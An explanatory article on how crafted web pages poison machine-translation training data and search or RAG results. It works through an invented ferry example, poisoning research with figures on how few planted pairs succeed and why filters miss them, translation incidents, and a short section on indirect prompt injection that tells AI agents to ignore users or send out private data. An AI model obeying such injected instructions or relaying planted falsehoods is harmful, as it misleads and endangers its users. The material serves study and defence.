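# Planted web text: how crafted pages mislead machine translation and search

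## How does web text come to steer translation and search systems?

Planted text is web text that someone writes or alters so that an automated system will learn from it or retrieve it. Machine translation systems learn from pages collected from the web, and if a false translation appears on enough of those pages, the system can start to produce it. Search systems, including AI tools that write answers from search results, score pages that anyone can publish, and a false page with a high score can reach the reader as an answer. In both cases, someone can mislead the system just by publishing a page, without breaking into anything, if the system's ordinary processing picks it up.

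An invented example applies to both kinds of system. A lakeside bus company wants passengers from its rival, the Ostwik ferry, so it publishes a travel page in German and English. Wherever the German text mentions the ferry, the English text has "the unsafe Ostwik ferry", and one paragraph claims that the boat failed its last inspection, when it actually passed.

### The training route

A planted page first has to enter a crawl, an automated collection of web pages. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes one of the largest such collections, releases a new archive about once a month; its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. The page does not have to be on a prominent site. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, found that the crawls that supply translation data often include blogs and other self-publishing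 sites.

A translation system learns mainly from parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations, such as "Die Fähre fährt um neun Uhr ab" and "The ferry leaves at nine". Software called a parallel data miner finds such pairs in the crawled pages and discards poor ones. Bitextor, the miner that Xu and colleagues tested, first uses a bilingual word list to match documents that look like translations of each other, then lines up the sentences within each matched pair of documents. A filter gives each sentence pair a confidence score and discards those below a threshold, and a last step removes duplicates. ParaCrawl, a public collection built with Bitextor, held 58.8 million German–English pairs in the version that Xu and colleagues used, far more than people could check by hand. The filtering is meant to remove noise, and as of 2021, they wrote, the standard miners had no component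 for detecting malicious content.

During training, the system adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the English half of each pair more probable given the German half. After training, it works without the page. Any influence the bus company has gained is spread across small changes to those numbers, so nobody can simply look it up.

Developers also use monolingual data, which is text in only one language, such as an English news article with no German version. In a common method called back-translation, a machine translates the English article into German, and the developer adds the resulting sentence pairs to the training set. Text from a page with no translation can therefore enter the training set too.

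### The retrieval route

A search engine also starts from a crawl, but it keeps what it finds in an index and consults that index for each query. Google describes its search as crawling, indexing and serving. While indexing, it analyses a page's text, title and images, groups pages with similar content and picks one page to represent each group. When someone enters a query, it returns the matching pages it rates highest for quality and relevance, with relevance depending on "hundreds of factors". It accepts no payment for a higher rank, and it does not promise to crawl, index or show any given page, so the bus company's page can drop out at each stage.

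Search systems can match text by exact words or by meaning. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical methods such as BM25 look for exact terms, so they do badly when a relevant page uses different words from the query (for example, "vessel" instead of "ferry"). Newer retrievers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, with similar texts having embeddings that are close together.

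Many AI search tools add one more step, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer from retrieved passages. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on such systems, give the standard form in two lines:

R(q, D) = Top_k { σ(E(q), E(D_i)) }

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the user's query and D is the collection of documents D_1 to D_N. The encoder E turns a text into an embedding, σ measures how close two embeddings are, and Top_k keeps the k documents with the highest values. The language model F then receives the query, those documents and a fixed set of instructions P, and produces the answer y. Suppose a traveller asks whether the Ostwik ferry is safe and k is five. If the bus company's paragraph is among the five documents, the model may well write that the boat failed its inspection. Whether it does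 depends on the other four documents and on the model.

### What the scores measure

Translation and search systems both choose their results using numbers computed from patterns in text. A translation system's probabilities reflect how often words occurred together in its training pairs. Keyword search counts matching terms. Link-based ranking moves a page up when well-linked pages link to it. In the RAG formula, a document affects its own selection only through its embedding.

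None of these quantities depends on whether the ferry passed its inspection. A passage saying that it passed and one saying that it failed have the same subject and share almost all their words, so they are likely to be about equally close to the traveller's question.

The systems are useful because their scores indirectly track truth. Most people who publish a translation are trying to get it right, so the most frequent translation of a word is usually a correct one. Similarly, people tend to link to pages they trust. These patterns hold as long as few people write pages to influence the scores. Planted text is written for that purpose, so it can mislead systems that rely on these patterns.

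Google's guide does not explain how the company judges quality and does not mention truth either way, so some of the company's many factors may well favour accurate pages. The filter in a parallel data miner comes fairly close to checking truth, since it estimates whether two sentences translate each other. But a ten-word sentence with one wrong word still looks like a translation by most measures, and the bus company needs to change only one word.

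### How soon, for how long, and who can undo it

Planted text usually takes effect sooner in search than in translation. A search engine can show a page once it has crawled and indexed it, without changing any model. *ToxicRAG* (2026) draws the same contrast for AI tools, noting that conventional data poisoning alters what a model has learned, whereas poisoning the collection behind a RAG system affects answers without retraining.

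When web text reaches a system through training, the crawl archive causes little of the delay. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the foundation collected that month's pages between August 7 and August 20 and published them on August 24. About a third of the 2.14 billion pages came from addresses it had never visited. A developer then has to mine the archive, train a system on the result and release it, which may take many months or never happen.

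Deleting a planted page does not change a model that has already trained on it, and copies of the page remain in published archives. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a 2023 paper, reports that an attacker does not need lasting control of a page. Wikipedia's official snapshots, which many datasets use, follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time a false edit to be included even if an editor reverts it soon after.

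It is less clear whether the effects of planted text survive further training. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a false translation learned in a first round of training almost disappeared after a second round on clean data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites other work in which planted behaviour survived further training. The attackers in that work controlled the model itself, which gave them much more influence than a web page would, so Xu and colleagues' result is probably the better guide here.

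In search, the effect lasts as long as the page stays in the index and keeps outscoring its competitors, which can still be a long time. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that planted content can persist across queries and sessions, so one insertion can mislead many users.

The routes differ most in how a page can be removed. A search company can drop a page from its index, and the page's owner can block crawling or indexing. On the training route, only the developer can act, and the options are poor. Vassilev and colleagues describe exact removal of a record's influence as retraining the model from scratch or from an earlier saved state. Approximate methods adjust the parameters instead, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. Further upstream, Common Crawl publishes a registry of the legal opt-out requests it has received from publishers.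 The registry serves publishers who want their own material left out, but gives no obvious help to a ferry operator who objects to somebody else's page. In 2025, *The Atlantic* accused the Common Crawl foundation of having lied to publishers about its activities, and the foundation called the article false and misleading.

So the ferry operator, which has the most reason to act, cannot remove the claim on either route. It can complain to the search company, or publish accurate pages and hope they score higher.

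### The threat model

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Xu and colleagues set out a threat model for machine translation, and most of the vocabulary comes from it.

The attacker wants to cause a chosen error on a chosen subject. The trigger is the word or phrase whose translation or answer the attacker wants to change. In the invented case, it is the German name of the Ostwik ferry. The toxin is the word the attacker wants added to the output or substituted in it, here "unsafe". A training pair that carries the false translation is a poison instance, and one that translates the trigger correctly is a clean instance. Xu and colleagues' main example substitutes a word, so that "help refugees" comes out as "stop refugees".

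The translation studies assume a black-box attack, in which the attacker does not know the model's design or parameters and cannot see, edit or add to the training data directly. The attacker can, however, publish web pages, and the developer trains partly on pages from the web. For search, *PIDP-Attack* (2026) similarly assumes that the attacker can insert a few passages into the collection a RAG system searches, for instance through automated collection or a site open to contributions, but cannot change the retriever, the language model or its standing instructions. That paper combines the planted passages with a second attack on the user's query, which a web page alone would not allow. Some other studies grant the attacker full knowledge of the retriever, so their results are better read as an upper bound on what an outsider could do.

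The poisoning budget measures the size of the attacker's effort, either as the number of planted items or as their share of all the data. Twenty poison instances in a training set of 200,000 pairs make a budget of 0.01%. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the system does what the attacker wanted. If 100 test sentences mention the ferry and 60 come out with "unsafe Ostwik ferry", the rate is 60%. Xu and colleagues count a success only when the exact false translation appears, while other studies use other rules. Vassilev and colleagues complain that such differences routinely make results in this field incomparable, so comparing percentages from different papers requires checking what each one counted.

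The attacker also needs the rest of the system to keep working, because a developer who sees quality fall will look for the cause and may remove the data responsible. Xu and colleagues therefore require that the system still translate the parts of the trigger and the toxin correctly when they occur separately, and that translations of ordinary text suffer little or not at all. Similarly, a planted page that turned up in search results for unrelated queries would draw complaints.

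Developers usually track translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations overlap with human reference translations. It counts shared runs of one to four words, and it reflects this sort of damage poorly. If the reference is "The Ostwik ferry leaves at nine.", the output "The unsafe Ostwik ferry leaves at nine." scores about 71. "The Ostwik ferry departs at nine.", a perfectly good translation, scores about 41 with the usual adjustment for short texts. BLEU is meant for whole test sets, where the damage affects the score even less because hardly any sentence mentions the ferry. Xu and colleagues found that the score on general text stayed about the same however many poison instances they added.

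### False claims and hidden instructions

Unlike the bus company's page, which contains false statements, a page used for indirect prompt injection contains commands. These commands, which may be invisible to human visitors, tell an AI agent to ignore its user's request or send private data elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in a single stream of text. Common Crawl examined 584,107 files that websites had published for language models to read and found prompt injections in a few of them.

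Sources differ on whether to separate corpus poisoning, which adds misleading passages to the collection a retriever searches, from documents that carry instructions. Tran and colleagues and *ToxicRAG* separate the two, while NIST's taxonomy classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's documents as indirect prompt injection, since both require control over something the model will read. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that strips commands out of retrieved pages would leave in the sentence about the failed inspection, which has the grammar and appearance of an ordinary statement about a boat.

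## Why would a translation system be sure of an absurd translation?

Google Translate used phrase-based statistical translation until Google began replacing it with neural networks in 2016. The older method scores translations by counting, which is how it can give an absurd translation a near-perfect score. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### From sentence pairs to a phrase table

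Training starts with parallel data, which is sentences paired with their translations. A program works out which words in each pair correspond, mostly from how often they appear together across the whole collection. It then extracts pairs of phrases whose words correspond only to each other. A phrase here is any run of adjacent words, grammatical or not.

In the lecture slides *Statistical Machine Translation*, Koehn (2007) uses the Spanish sentence "Maria no daba una bofetada a la bruja verde" and its translation, "Mary did not slap the green witch". This sentence pair yields 17 phrase pairs, including "verde" with "green", "bruja verde" with "green witch", and the two complete sentences. A single bad sentence pair can therefore add many bad phrase pairs.

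The system stores all the phrase pairs in a phrase table, along with their probabilities. For a foreign phrase f and an English phrase e, the forward probability is:

p(e|f) = count(f, e) / count(f)

Here count(f, e) is the number of times the program extracted f and e together, and count(f) is the number of times it extracted f with any translation.

Suppose three correct sentence pairs on the web mention the Ostwik ferry, and the bus company publishes 40 more in which "Ostwik-Fähre" becomes "unsafe Ostwik ferry". If the program matches all three English words to the German name, the false translation gets a probability of 40/43, or 0.93, and the correct one gets 0.07. If the ferry were world-famous and there were 50,000 correct pairs, the same 40 planted pairs would give the false translation a probability of 40/50,040, or 0.0008.

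### How the decoder chooses

The phrase table provides only part of the score. Another part comes from a language model, trained on English text alone, which estimates p(e), the probability of a string of words as English. *Phrasetable Smoothing for Statistical Machine Translation* (Foster, Kuhn and Johnson, 2006) used a trigram model, in which the probability of each word depends on the two words before it. The language model favours natural English and does not take the German sentence into account.

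A program called the decoder divides the German sentence into phrases, looks up their translations, tries them in different orders and keeps the combination with the highest score. In the textbook version, it looks for the English sentence that maximises

p(f|e) × p(e)

This comes from Bayes' rule, by which p(e|f) equals p(f|e) × p(e) / p(f). The last term is the same for every candidate translation, so the decoder can ignore it. Working systems add more terms, for such things as sentence length and word order, and give each term a weight:

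score(e) = λ₁ log p(e|f) + λ₂ log p(f|e) + λ₃ log p(e) + …

The developer sets the weights to get the best BLEU score on a sample of text.

The weights can decide which translation wins, even in a simplified system that uses only the forward probability and the language model. Suppose the language model rates "The Ostwik ferry leaves at nine" as 50 times more probable than the same sentence with "unsafe" in it, while the phrase table favours the false version by 40 to 3, or about 13 to 1. With equal weights, the correct version wins by almost 4 to 1. If the language model has half the weight of the phrase table, its advantage shrinks to the square root of 50, about 7, and the false version wins by almost 2 to 1. The developer chose the weights for average quality, so whether they produce the right translation of this sentence is a matter of luck. With 50,000 correct pairs instead of 3, the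 phrase table itself would favour the correct version by 1,250 to 1.

Systems differ in which probabilities they use. Chen, Kuhn and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking and Transforming Feature Functions*, write that the best systems typically include both the forward probability, p(e|f), and the backward probability, p(f|e). Foster and colleagues scored with the backward probability and used the forward one only to shortlist 30 translations for each phrase.

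The backward probability gives less protection. The English phrase "unsafe Ostwik ferry" appears only on the planted pages, always as the translation of "Ostwik-Fähre", so its backward probability is 40/40, or 1, even if there are 50,000 correct pairs. The correct translation also gets 1, so the language model has to reject the false one. It normally will, because the phrase is rare in English, but it does so less reliably if its training data also includes the planted English text.

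### What a probability of 1 is worth

A phrase that appears only once in the training data, in a junk sentence pair, has a forward probability of 1/1. Foster and colleagues call this the most obvious example of overfitting in phrase tables, because such a pair gets a higher probability than pairs with far more evidence. Suppose translators have rendered the German "Schiff" as "ship" 30,000 times, "boat" 15,000 times and "vessel" 5,000 times. "Ship" then has a forward probability of only 0.6.

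A translation system can be "sure" of an absurd translation simply because its training data contains no other translation of the same text. The probability it assigns reflects how common a translation is in that data compared with the alternatives. It does not reflect how many examples there were, who wrote them or whether they were any good.

Entries with this little support are very common. Johnson, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Improving Translation Quality by Discarding Most of the Phrasetable*, built a French–English table of 9.3 million entries from 688,031 sentence pairs of European Parliament proceedings. In about half of the entries, each phrase occurred in only one sentence pair. They then tested how likely the two phrases in each entry were to occur together that often by chance. With this test, they could discard roughly 90% of the table without lowering the BLEU score in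 most cases, and sometimes the score rose.

This pruning removes accidental pairings, but it would keep the planted translation in the bus company example. Johnson and colleagues' test gives higher scores to pairings that are harder to explain by chance, and a cut-off of 20 was enough to discard that 90%. In a training set of a million sentence pairs, the planted translation would score about 433 by the same formula, because forty repetitions of the same pairing are not a coincidence.

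Smoothing, the more usual remedy, shifts some probability away from the observed counts. One version subtracts a fixed discount D from every count and spreads the freed probability according to a less detailed model. If D is 0.7, the probability of a translation whose source phrase was seen only once falls from 1 to a little over 0.3, while that of the planted translation falls only from 0.93 to about 0.91. Foster and colleagues found that every kind of smoothing they tried on European languages beat raw frequencies by at least 0.45 BLEU points, and the best methods typically gained about one point.

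Even for junk seen only once, smoothing may not change the output. The decoder chooses among translations in the table, so if the only entry for a phrase is junk, the decoder can still choose it even when its probability is only 0.3. Chen and colleagues proposed giving the decoder the three underlying counts (for the pair, the foreign phrase and the English phrase) instead of the two ratios. The system could then at least distinguish one out of one from 50,000 out of 50,000.

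### The lorem ipsum case

In 2014, people noticed Google Translate producing confident nonsense of this sort when translating "lorem ipsum" from Latin. The phrase begins a standard filler text, a scrambled passage of Cicero that designers use until the real text is ready. Type foundries and page-layout software spread it, and many website templates include it by default.

Krebs on Security (2014) reported that a researcher known as "Kraeh3n" was proofreading a document containing this filler when she noticed that Google Translate turned "lorem ipsum" into "China". She and Michael Shoukry, a researcher at the security company FireEye, tried variations. Capitalising both words gave "NATO". Reversing them gave "The Internet" or, with capitals, "The Company", a nickname for the CIA. "Lorem ipsum ipsum ipsum Lorem" became "China is very very sexy", and other words from the passage produced "Russia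 May Be Suffering". The results changed slightly from day to day.

Shoukry told Google what they had found. Just before midnight on August 16, 2014, Google Translate began translating the Latin "lorem" only as "lorem". A Google spokesman said that the company had fixed a bug in which the system aligned the Latin boilerplate with unrelated English text, and that there had been no security vulnerability.

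Kraeh3n was convinced it was deliberate. She thought someone had learned to manipulate the suggestions that Google accepted from users, and had chosen a text nobody would normally translate to pass covert messages. Shoukry also found the choice of text suspiciously clever, because people see it so often that they ignore it.

People who worked on machine translation were unimpressed. In Language Log's *Lorem China*, the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that Google's explanation made more sense. Software that looks for parallel text on the web will find sites where one language version is finished and another still contains filler. It can then treat the filler as a Latin translation of the English. There was little genuine Latin–English text to outweigh these false pairs, so the count formula could give them high probabilities.

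A commenter on the Krebs article who said he worked in machine translation similarly thought the system had a huge number of extremely weak matches for "lorem ipsum" and no strong one, so its choice was statistical noise. "China" probably came up so often because these systems train heavily on news. The weak matches would also explain why the output was so unstable. If many candidates are almost tied, a capital letter or a small update to the data can change which one the system picks.

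Other outputs fit Google's account better than the idea of a secret code. When commenters pasted in longer stretches of filler, they got "real estate", "official website" and "mass market commodity", as one would expect if the filler had been paired with ordinary commercial websites. In the other direction, the English word "placeholder" became "Lorem ipsum". One Language Log reader described a church whose multilingual welcome sign had "Lorem ipsum" as the Latin.

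The remaining evidence for a plot is weak. Leonid Bershidsky, a Bloomberg columnist, claimed in Gulf News' *Don't use Google Translate to annoy trolls* that someone had tampered with the service to create a puzzle clue for the Defcon hacker convention. A commenter at Krebs on Security had already pointed out that the Latin in that puzzle was real Latin. Google's explanation is unconfirmed because the company never published the sentence pairs responsible, but it accounts for far more of what people saw than a plot does.

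### "Mordor" and "Saudi Arabia"

Two incidents in 2016 are harder to explain by junk data. In early January, Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" as the Russian for "Mordor", the land of evil in *The Lord of the Rings*. RFE/RL confirmed this on January 5 in *Google Translate Makes Russia 'Mordor,' Lavrov 'Sad Little Horse'*, and reported that the surname of Russia's foreign minister was translated as "sad little horse". Ukrainian media also said that "Russians" became "occupiers", but RFE/RL could not reproduce that. The errors lasted at least most of a day.

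Google said that translating Russia as "Mordor" was simply a mistake. Its press office, quoted in Meduza's *Spokesperson explains why Google Translate thought Russia is Tolkien’s land of evil* (2016), explained that the service works automatically from patterns in hundreds of millions of documents. Lorenzetti (2016), in *Google Translate Mistakes Russia for J.R.R. Tolkein’s ‘Mordor’*, added that the patterns likely arose because some Ukrainians had been using such terms for Russia since it annexed Crimea.

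Shoukry rejected this too. He told HowStuffWorks that the words showed intent and that a computer could not have come up with them. He suspected abuse of the feature that lets users submit and approve translations. His argument from intent is weak. If Ukrainians called Russia "Mordor" online and meant it, a system could copy the insult without anyone trying to influence the system.

A better reason for doubt is the number of correct translations. "Russian Federation" is a country's official name, so it must appear in a great many ordinary Ukrainian–Russian translations. Those should outweigh a few hundred jokes, just as 50,000 correct pairs outweighed the 40 planted ones. Bershidsky argued that a small group could change a translation because proper names are rare in bilingual text, which is plausible for a minister's surname but much less so for Russia.

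User suggestions could explain the result if Google gave them extra weight. Gizmodo's *Google Fixed a Bug Where “Russia” Automatically Translated to “Mordor”* reported that they were supposedly not the cause, but the statement it quotes says only that the service works without human translators and doesn't mention suggestions. The cause is uncertain, though pure accident is a less convincing explanation here than for lorem ipsum.

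In the other incident, in August 2016, Microsoft's Bing translator rendered "Daesh", the Arabic acronym for the Islamic State group, as "Saudi Arabia", and many Saudis called for a boycott. A Microsoft spokesperson told Verger (2016) that the company had fixed the error within hours of learning about it. Mamdouh Najjar, a Microsoft vice president in Saudi Arabia, apologised for what he called an unintentional mistake.

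The Independent's *Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'* also reports Najjar's explanation, which was that Bing used crowdsourced translations and that an alternative could take the top spot if more than 1,000 people proposed it. The Independent presents this as the cause, but Digital Journal describes it as Najjar's speculation and says the cause remained uncertain. If he was right, a coordinated campaign could have changed the translation without publishing any web pages.

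Each explanation points to a different weakness. Filler text gets in when a miner wrongly matches unrelated texts as translations. Users who abuse a suggestion feature bypass the web, and the company can respond by raising the threshold, checking the suggestions or closing the feature. Planted pages enter through the crawl, as the filler did, but someone writes them to look like good translations. Nobody in the disputes over these three cases produced a page written to mislead the translator, so none is a documented attack of that kind. The lorem ipsum case does suggest that planted pages could have got in the same way, since text that nobody intended as a translation apparently got through the miner and changed the output.

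### Why neural systems produce fluent nonsense

Neural systems have no phrase table, but they can produce equally strange results. Language Log's *Electric sheep*, from April 2017, discusses what Google's newer system did with repeated meaningless syllables. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum had observed that repeating a two-character Thai sequence 18 to 24 times gave "This is how it is supposed to be", and that a 25th repetition produced something different.

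Liberman's explanation starts with Google's use of a recurrent network, which feeds its earlier results back into itself. After training on ordinary text, such a network can generate endless new text in the same style, even when it has nothing to translate. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained one on Shakespeare, and it produced speeches with named characters and roughly the right rhythm. Another, trained on Wikipedia, produced encyclopaedia-style articles with no real subject.

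A translator has the same ability, and the source sentence normally guides its output. When the source is meaningless and unlike anything in the training data, it provides little guidance, but the translator still produces fluent language. Because of the feedback, a small change in the input, such as one more syllable, can also change the output completely. Liberman added that more training text makes the inventions more vivid.

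At each step, a neural translator gives every token (a word or a piece of one) a raw score z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z_token) / Σ exp(z)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, so the probabilities always add up to 1 and some token always ranks first, however odd the input. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With just two tokens, raw scores of 2 and 0 would give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so would scores of 12 and 10. As with the phrase table, a high probability means that one option scored higher than the others, but it is a poor guide to how well any of them fits.

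Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. After "This is how it is supposed", the next word is almost certainly "to", regardless of the Thai text. Most of the words in a fluent translation can therefore have high probabilities because the English is predictable, even when the translation is unrelated to the source.

When a reader called such output the system's "most probable translation", Liberman replied that probability was not really an applicable concept. He wrote that the older systems at least tried to estimate probabilities, although using obviously false assumptions, whereas the newer ones just map inputs to outputs. That seems right for strings of repeated syllables, but it is too strong for ordinary sentences. Training pushes the token probabilities towards the frequencies in the training pairs, so they indicate what translators usually wrote in similar contexts.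 If those translators mostly wrote "unsafe", a high probability for "unsafe" reflects the training data accurately.

Liberman thought developers could stop most of the nonsense by adding a component that recognises very unlikely input, though he expected some failures on normal-looking text to remain. Such a component would not help the ferry operator, because a question about when the Ostwik ferry leaves is ordinary German.

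## How do planted bilingual pages change a translation?

To change a translation, an attacker has to get enough false pairs past the miner to outweigh the correct ones. Xu and colleagues measured how many false pairs got through and how many it took to change the output, using a miner and translation systems that were standard around 2020.

### How a miner turns pages into training pairs

The documentation of Bitextor, the miner they tested, lists five stages: crawling, pre-processing, document alignment, sentence alignment and post-processing.

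*ParaCrawl*, by Bañón, Chen and colleagues, describes how they built the ParaCrawl collection with Bitextor. They searched Common Crawl's data for websites with enough text in both languages, which gave them 19,616 candidates for German and English, and then crawled those sites themselves. An early check had shown that Common Crawl contained only 5% of a set of useful pages. After the crawl, pre-processing removes the formatting and identifies the language of the remaining text.

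Document alignment identifies which German pages are translations of which English pages. It usually compares only pages from the same website, to keep the number of comparisons manageable. One method uses a bilingual word list to measure how much the words of two pages overlap, and combines this with other clues, such as similar addresses, links and images. Another translates the German pages into English by machine and looks for English pages with the same distinctive words.

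Sentence alignment pairs up the sentences in two matched pages, assuming that a translation keeps them in roughly the same order. Hunalign, the aligner Xu and colleagues used, relies on a bilingual dictionary.

These stages let in a lot of junk because Bañón and colleagues wanted to miss as few real translations as possible and left the cleaning until last. For German and English, they kept 36.9 million of 5.04 billion candidate pairs, or 0.7%.

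A filter called Bicleaner does most of the cleaning. It first applies 37 rules to discard obvious noise, such as sentence pairs in which one side is much longer than the other, both sides are in the same language, or the text is mostly symbols (Ramírez-Sánchez, Zaragoza-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2020, *Bifixer and Bicleaner*). A classifier then scores each remaining pair from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). ParaCrawl's official releases contain only pairs that score above 0.7. A companion tool, Bifixer, marks duplicates for removal, including sentences that differ only in capitals, accents or digits.

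Mined text is valuable to developers even though some errors get through. When Bañón and colleagues added ParaCrawl to a standard training set of 5.8 million sentence pairs, the BLEU score for German-to-English translation rose from 31.2 to 34.0.

### The mining test

Xu and colleagues downloaded 48 pairs of German and English news pages about refugees, all published in 2020, from the UN refugee agency's website. They made poison instances from genuine sentence pairs about helping refugees by leaving the German unchanged and replacing "help refugees" with "stop refugees" in the English.

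They prepared 144 of these instances, 48 in each of three length groups. For each group, they added one instance to each pair of pages and ran Bitextor with Bicleaner's threshold at 0.7. For comparison, they also ran it on the same pages with correct sentence pairs instead.

| Length of the English sentence | Poison instances that passed | Clean instances that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3–10 words | 40.3% | 47.9% |
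| 20–30 words | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 50–97 words | 17.3% | 23.6% |
| Average | 35.2% | 42.3% |

The miner discarded most of the poison instances, but it also discarded most of the clean ones. The false word lowered the pass rate by only about 7 percentage points, or three to four sentences in a group of 48. Length mattered much more. Even correct pairs in the longest group passed less than half as often as those in the medium group.

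The test used only one false phrase and pages from one professionally translated website, so the pass rates could be quite different on other sites. But the small gap between true and false pairs makes sense given how the filter works.

### Why the filter misses a changed word

Bicleaner estimates whether two sentences are translations of each other. It uses a probabilistic dictionary to check whether the words in one have likely counterparts in the other, and it compares superficial features such as length, capital letters and punctuation.

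Suppose a bus company takes a 19-word English sentence and its correct German translation, in which every English word has a counterpart, and adds "unsafe" to the English. Then 19 of the 20 English words still have a counterpart, and the length, capitals and punctuation have hardly changed. Honest translators often leave more than one word unmatched because they rephrase. A filter strict enough to reject the planted pair on this evidence would also reject many good translations.

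Small differences in meaning are also common in text that nobody planted. *Bifixer and Bicleaner* reports a manual check of 100 sentence pairs from a cleaned collection of Wikipedia text, of which 30 had problems, including 10 with translation errors. *Beyond Noise* (2021), a study of such differences, notes that Wikipedia articles in two languages often contain sentences that share important content without being exact translations. It describes these pairs as a noisy but potentially useful training signal, which a developer would lose by discarding them all.

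Other miners compare embeddings of whole sentences, and near-copies are a problem for them too. *xSIM++* (Chen, Heffernan and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 997 English sentences and altered copies of them, made by replacing an adjective with its opposite, adding or removing a negation, or changing a name or number. The miner's encoder has to match each foreign sentence with the correct English one among all the near-copies.

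An older test without near-copies had become too easy, with existing methods reaching 0% error for many language pairs. It also correctly predicted which of two encoders would mine better training data for a translator only 35% of the time, compared with 72% for the test with near-copies. This suggests that much of the difference between good and bad mining comes from telling near-copies apart.

A planted page makes the task even harder than it is in the *xSIM++* test, where the correct English sentence was always available and only had to score higher than the altered ones. On the bus company's page, the only English sentence that matches the German is the false one, and it only has to score above the threshold.

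Newer pipelines use Bicleaner AI, a neural version of the filter that may well catch more changes of meaning. *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2024) describes a pipeline that keeps pairs scoring above 0.5, although scores from the two versions may not be comparable. Mozilla's *Pipeline steps* describes another, which lets developers set a different threshold for each dataset. Xu and colleagues tested only the older version of the filter, so their pass rates may not apply to current pipelines.

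### How many planted pairs it takes

To measure the effect on translation, Xu and colleagues added poison instances directly to the training data instead of planting them on the web, so that they could control the numbers exactly. The attacker here supplies both the German and the English. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021), which studies attacks through text in only one language, calls this setting "much easier".

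The researchers' small training set contained about 197,000 German–English sentence pairs from transcribed talks. They trained a Transformer, a neural design already common in commercial translation, on this set, making 30 passes through the data.

The researchers attacked two phrases, covering the different grammatical forms of the German words. They added "illegal" before "immigrant" and again changed "help refugees" to "stop refugees". They then had the system translate real German sentences that were not in its training data. They used 256 test sentences for "help refugees", and 5,000 for "immigrant" in each of three repetitions.

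In the first experiment, the researchers removed all correct examples of the phrase from the training data, so the system could learn it only from the poison instances. This imitates the situation of a name that has just appeared in the news, which is similar to that of a small ferry that hardly anyone writes about.

With 16 poison instances, or 0.008% of the training set, over 60% of the test sentences about helping refugees were translated with "stop refugees". Xu and colleagues report a success rate of at least 65% with 32 instances. The rate rose fastest between 2 and 16 instances for "help refugees", and between 16 and 32 for "immigrant". Beyond those ranges, extra instances made less difference, and several thousand brought the rate close to 100%.

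The poison instances were the only evidence the system had, as with the phrase-table entries that had no competing entries, and the system went through them 30 times.

Adding more planted pairs also tended to raise BLEU, a measure of translation quality, on sentences containing the word "immigrant" or "illegal". Apart from one word, the planted sentences were good translations, so they probably taught the system useful vocabulary for the subject. A developer who checked the scores on these sentences might conclude that the attacker's website was a good source and use more text from it.

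### When correct translations compete

Most names and phrases already have correct translations in the training data. Xu and colleagues tested how much these protect against poisoning by adding 16, 128 or 1,024 clean instances to the training set alongside the poison instances.

For "immigrant", adding just 16 clean instances roughly doubled the number of poison instances the attacker needed to reach an 80% success rate. For "help refugees", success rose fastest between 2 and 16 poison instances when there were no clean instances, and between 512 and 1,024 when there were 1,024 clean ones. When one kind of instance greatly outnumbered the other, it determined nearly all the translations.

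In the phrase tables of older systems, only the ratio of false to correct pairs would matter. Sixteen of each give the false translation a probability of 0.5, and so do 1,024 of each. But when Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of poison and clean instances on the neural system, the attack became more successful as both numbers grew from 16 to 128 to 1,024. They concluded that the absolute numbers matter more than the ratio.

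The researchers do not explain why. A network may need a certain number of examples before it can reliably produce an unusual phrase at all. In a related experiment, systems with four or fewer correct examples of "immigrant" in their last round of training failed to produce even that word. With only 16 poison instances and 16 clean ones, the system may not yet have learned to put "illegal" before "immigrant".

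If this pattern holds more widely, a developer cannot rely on a fixed ratio of correct to planted examples, because one correct pair for every false one would protect less against a large attack than against a small one.

### Which words and systems were easiest to attack

Since correct examples compete with planted ones, a rare trigger should be easier to attack than a common one. Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that attacks on ten well-known names were all generally effective. They used 32 poison instances for each name and 1,000 test sentences. For five organisations, including Google and Stanford University, the false translation added a phishing address after the name. For five historical figures, including Mozart and Einstein, it added the word "fraud" before the name. These names were probably not very common in their small collection of talks, so we can't infer much from this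 about attacking "Google" in a large commercial system.

They also tried ten toxins for "immigrants", ranging from "honest" and "courageous" to "cheap" and "unskilled". Positive and negative words worked about equally well. Rarer words tended to work better, with a correlation of −0.47 between a word's frequency in the training data and the success rate.

Xu and colleagues call a word's rarity a good predictor of the attack's success, which seems too strong. With ten words, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about one time in six. Their explanation is still plausible. The system learns how to use a rare word mostly from the poison instances, so it learns the usage the attacker wants.

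Xu and colleagues compared three neural translation designs and found that the most accurate, the Transformer, was also the easiest to poison. On the ordinary test set, the Transformer had a BLEU score of 29.6, the convolutional network 26.9 and the recurrent network 25.2. The Transformer also had the highest attack success rate at every number of poison instances tested, and the recurrent network was the most resistant.

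The size of the networks does not explain this. The Transformer had 61 million parameters, fewer than the convolutional network's 187 million and the recurrent network's 129 million. Xu and colleagues suggest that a better system learns more from its examples, including the false ones. Three designs are too few to establish a general rule, but these results give no reason to expect better translation to protect against planted text.

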